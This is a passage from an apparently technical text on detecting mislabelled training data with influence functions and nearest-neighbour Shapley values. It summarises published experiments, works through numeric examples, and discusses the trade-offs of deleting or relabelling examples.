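Jørgensen and colleagues studied labelling bias, in which errors are concentrated in one group. They used only the 4s and 9s from the handwritten digits, about 5,900 of each, and relabelled 20 per cent of the 9s as 4s. They trained a small convolutional network on these labels, then averaged each training image's influence over all the misclassified test images. To make the inverse Hessian easy to compute, they kept only its diagonal.

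Flagging every image whose average harm exceeded 0.5 caught almost 90 per cent of the relabelled digits and only 0.40 per cent of the others. (The figure in the paper's conclusion is "over 90%", slightly higher than in its results section.) These rates correspond to about 1,070 real errors and 42 false alarms, so 96 per cent of the flagged images were mislabelled. For one misclassified 9, the ten most harmful training images were all 9s with the wrong label, and the ten most helpful were 9s with the correct label.

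The setting is favourable, though. There are two classes and the label errors go in one direction, so most of the mistakes they cause will be 9s that the network reads as 4s. Jørgensen and colleagues averaged over these queries. They also knew which labels were wrong when they examined the possible thresholds, and they did not include training loss as a baseline.

The flags are less useful when fewer labels are wrong. At the same detection rates, about 69 per cent of the flagged images would be mislabelled if 1 per cent of the dataset's labels were wrong, but only about 18 per cent would be if 0.1 per cent were wrong.

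The second test used chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. The task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the positive labels to negative, used a pretrained ResNet-18 and computed the Hessian for its last layer only. The relabelled scans again had higher harm scores on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the correctly labelled scans than in the first test. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had a changed label.

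Jørgensen and colleagues consider three out of ten more than chance would produce. But if the two classes were equally large and all ten scans had a negative label, about 17 per cent of the candidates would have a changed label, and ten chosen at random would include three or more of them about 22 per cent of the time. The averages over all misclassified scans are better evidence. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned the complex scans well, or that the last layer may not represent the network adequately.

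Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) presented an earlier method that explicitly takes classes into account in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, which worked with text and program code. They average a training example's influence over each class in a clean reference set, then rank the example by its lowest class average. They reason that a mislabelled example does the most harm to its true class, while its influence on unrelated classes is small and noisy.

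The gradient product for the final layer shows why the lowest class average can work better than the overall average. Suppose a ten-class network gives every image a probability of 0.90 for its true class and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. For a beagle mislabelled as a walker hound, the product of the errors is −0.100 with a beagle query, 0.110 with a walker hound query and −0.001 with a query from any other class. If the features were equally similar in all cases, the overall average would be close to zero, because the help to the walker hounds would cancel the harm to the beagles. The lowest class average would still be −0.100.

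On a task with three classes of sentence pairs and 20 per cent wrong labels, ranking by the lowest class average found errors more accurately and more consistently than ranking by the ordinary average for most of the influence formulas tested. The exception was the gradient product with size removed. Mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients, so removing size discards information that helps to find them. Hanawa and colleagues found that removing size made lists of similar images more relevant to the query, so the best formula for explaining a prediction may differ from the best one for finding errors. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues used 50 clean examples per class and saw no significant change when they used between 10 and 1,000.

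The same rule is easy to apply to an NW vote. In the table of walker hounds, the mislabelled photograph's average over the beagle queries is −0.105, the lowest of the four. The class it harms most is a plausible guess at its correct label. The rule would suggest the same class for the photograph that merely looks like a beagle, which has an average of −0.062.

### Shapley values for nearest neighbours

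Support influence removes an image from the full support set, whereas the Shapley value averages the image's effect over all subsets of the others. If $v(S)$ measures how good a prediction from the subset $S$ is, the value of image $i$ among $N$ images is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \text{ without } i} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Equivalently, if we add the images one at a time in a random order, $\phi_i$ is the average improvement when we add image $i$. A positive value means the image is helpful.

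*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* gives an exact shortcut for a classifier in which the $K$ nearest images each have an equal vote. Jia and colleagues define $v$ as the number of these votes for the true label, divided by $K$. They sort the images from nearest to farthest and start with the farthest. Let $m_i$ be 1 if image $i$ has the true label and 0 otherwise. If there are at least $K$ images, then

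$$\phi_N = \frac{m_N}{N}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

The shortcut works because two images next to each other in the order are almost interchangeable. Swapping one for the other changes the vote only if exactly one of their labels matches the query's and fewer than $K$ closer images have already arrived. The first fraction is the change in the vote, and the second is the probability that fewer than $K$ closer images have arrived. With $K = 1$, this probability is $1/i$, the chance that a given image arrives before the $i - 1$ images closer to the query.

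Here are the values for the beagle query and its five support images with $K = 1$, treating B as slightly closer than E. The last two columns show the values after we add an identical copy of C. "Removal" is the accuracy lost when we remove the image from the full set, so a negative number again means the image is harmful.

| Image | Removal | Shapley value | Removal, with a copy of C | Shapley value, with a copy of C |
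|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (walker hound) | −1 | −0.583 | 0 | −0.217 |
| Copy of C | – | – | 0 | −0.217 |
| A (beagle) | 0 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.283 |
| D (walker hound) | 0 | −0.083 | 0 | −0.050 |
| B (beagle) | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.200 |
| E (redbone) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the copy present, removing any single image changes nothing, because at least one copy of C remains as the nearest neighbour. All six images would therefore seem irrelevant from their removal scores. The Shapley values still show that both copies are harmful, since each one causes the mistake in the subsets that lack the other. The two copies have equal values because the Shapley value is defined to give equal values to images that contribute equally.

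This matters for label errors if somebody uploaded the same mislabelled photograph twice. The advantage is smaller for an NW vote, where both copies keep nonzero scores.

Shapley values also add up over queries, so a user can average each image's values over a validation set and inspect the images with the lowest averages. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, tested this on 13 datasets with 10 per cent of the labels flipped and $K = 5$. They also corrected the accuracy measure. The original divides by $K$ even if a subset has fewer than $K$ images, and gives an empty subset zero accuracy instead of the accuracy of a random guess. The correction barely affected the results. For the five dogs, it would lower every value by 0.067 and leave their order unchanged.

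Of the images with the lowest tenth of the values, 86 per cent were mislabelled for handwritten digits, 68 per cent for small pictures of clothing and 18 per cent for CIFAR-10. A random tenth would contain 10 per cent. Since a tenth of the images in each set had been deliberately mislabelled, these percentages are also the shares of errors found. The results vary this much because the method depends on distances. As with a support influence total, if the distances don't bring images of the same class together, an image's neighbours are little help in judging whether its label is right.

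A real user doesn't know how many labels are wrong, so Wang and Jia also tried a rule that splits the values into two clusters and flags any image below the lower cluster's centre. This rule's F1 score was 0.529 for the digits, compared with 0.86 for the first rule. Its score for CIFAR-10 was 0.043.

For a weighted vote among $K$ neighbours, Jia and colleagues' exact method takes time that grows as $N^K$. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) presents a faster method. Lyu and Peng describe its running time as proportional to $N^2$ when $K$ and the number of weight levels are fixed. For the full NW vote with cross-entropy loss, summed support influence is still the easy option, with the group formula used wherever a search finds duplicates.

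### Harmful images with correct labels

High detection rates in these tests show that mislabelled images tend to be harmful, but not that a harmful image is probably mislabelled. In Jørgensen and colleagues' example of a misread 4, the six harmful 2s came from the original digits, with no planted errors. Deleting them would remove examples of a way people really write the digit 2.

Ambiguous images get scores similar to those of mislabelled ones. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) sampled ImageNet images at different levels of self-influence. Those from the highest tenth were either mislabelled or cluttered scenes with more in them than the labelled object, while in the lowest tenth the object usually filled most of the picture. In Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish data, the training image that the model was least sure about showed both a dog and a fish, so the label "dog" would be correct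 but incomplete.

Rare images are a more serious problem, since they may be the only examples of something the classifier needs to learn. In the table, the walker hound with unusual colouring has a total of −0.48, mainly because the validation set contains no dog like it. If somebody added two such dogs to the validation set and the photograph had a weight of 0.30 in each of their votes, its total would rise to 0.19, and it would count as helpful instead of harmful even though the model and the label were the same.

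*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* uses self-influence to find the rare images that conflict with a misleading pattern in the training set, because these images, like mislabelled ones, contradict what the model has learned. For instance, if most dark-stained slides show tumours, a healthy dark-stained slide conflicts with the pattern. An engineer who deleted every image with high self-influence would also delete the examples that could teach the network to ignore the stain.

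A typical image can look harmful when the validation set has more images of one class than another. Suppose the set had 30 beagles and 10 walker hounds instead of 10 of each. The typical walker hound's total would fall from 0.40 to −0.01, because it slightly harms beagle queries and there would be three times as many of them. A user who deleted images with negative totals would then remove ordinary examples of the less common breed. Averaging the scores within each class before adding them prevents this by giving the two breeds equal weight.

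### Deleting and relabelling

In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether deleting training examples with negative scores improves a logistic regression. They computed each example's influence on a validation set, deleted the most harmful examples, up to 5 per cent of the total, and retrained the model. They did this on four datasets, including one of face photographs, and compared the results with random deletion. Accuracy hardly improved on three of the datasets, but it rose by 10 per cent on the fourth, a table of bank customers. On the other three, the scores of the deleted examples quickly approached zero, so the researchers suspect that those models were already close to the best possible accuracy.

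Deletion helped more when many labels were wrong. In another experiment, the data arrived in ten batches, each with a third of its labels flipped, and the researchers deleted 10 per cent of each batch before training on it. Deletion made accuracy much higher on every dataset except the bank one. The size of a negative score therefore seems a poor guide to how much deletion will help, unless there is other evidence that the data contains errors.

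The choice of measure also affects which examples count as harmful. Chhabra and colleagues ran further tests in which an attacker had added misleading examples to make a model less fair. They scored each training example by its effect on the gap between two groups' average predictions, rather than on the loss, and deleted about 10 per cent of the examples. On a dataset about drug use, this narrowed the gap from 0.225 to 0.090 after one kind of attack, but accuracy fell from 0.657 to 0.616. After another, the gap narrowed from 0.501 to 0.142 and accuracy fell only from 0.665 to 0.657. The examples that widened the gap evidently included some that helped the model make correct predictions.

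These accuracies cover both groups together, so we can't tell from them which group received worse predictions after the deletion. In the NW example, deleting either of two photographs would reduce the overall loss, but one deletion would raise the loss on the walker hounds much more than the other. Deleting the mislabelled beagle would lower the total loss on the ten beagles by 1.05 and raise it on the ten walker hounds by 0.07. Deleting the walker hound that looks like a beagle would lower the loss on the beagles by 0.62 and raise it on the walker hounds by 0.36.

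Correcting a wrong label is usually better than deleting the image, because it keeps a useful example of the right class. In Koh and Liang's spam experiment, the simulated inspector corrected only the wrong labels, so checking a correctly labelled email took time but lost no data. Deleting the top-ranked emails without checking them would have removed correctly labelled ones too.

Zhu and Cangelosi propose a way to correct a label without retraining, by adjusting the parameters directly. They present it as future work and don't test it, and their printed formula has the wrong sign. The shift should be

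$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\bigl[\nabla L(z) - \nabla L(\tilde z)\bigr]$$

where $\tilde z$ is the image with its corrected label. In the one-parameter model with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose the 10 should have been a 2. The two gradients at $\theta = 4$ are −6 and 2, so the shift is −8/4 = −2 and the new parameter is 2, the mean of the corrected values. The printed version subtracts the gradients in the opposite order and gives 6.

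With an NW head, an engineer can correct a label in the support set and every later vote will use the new label, though the extractor will still have been trained on the old one. Before deleting or relabelling a whole batch, the engineer should compare each class's accuracy with and without the change, on labelled images that weren't used to choose the batch.
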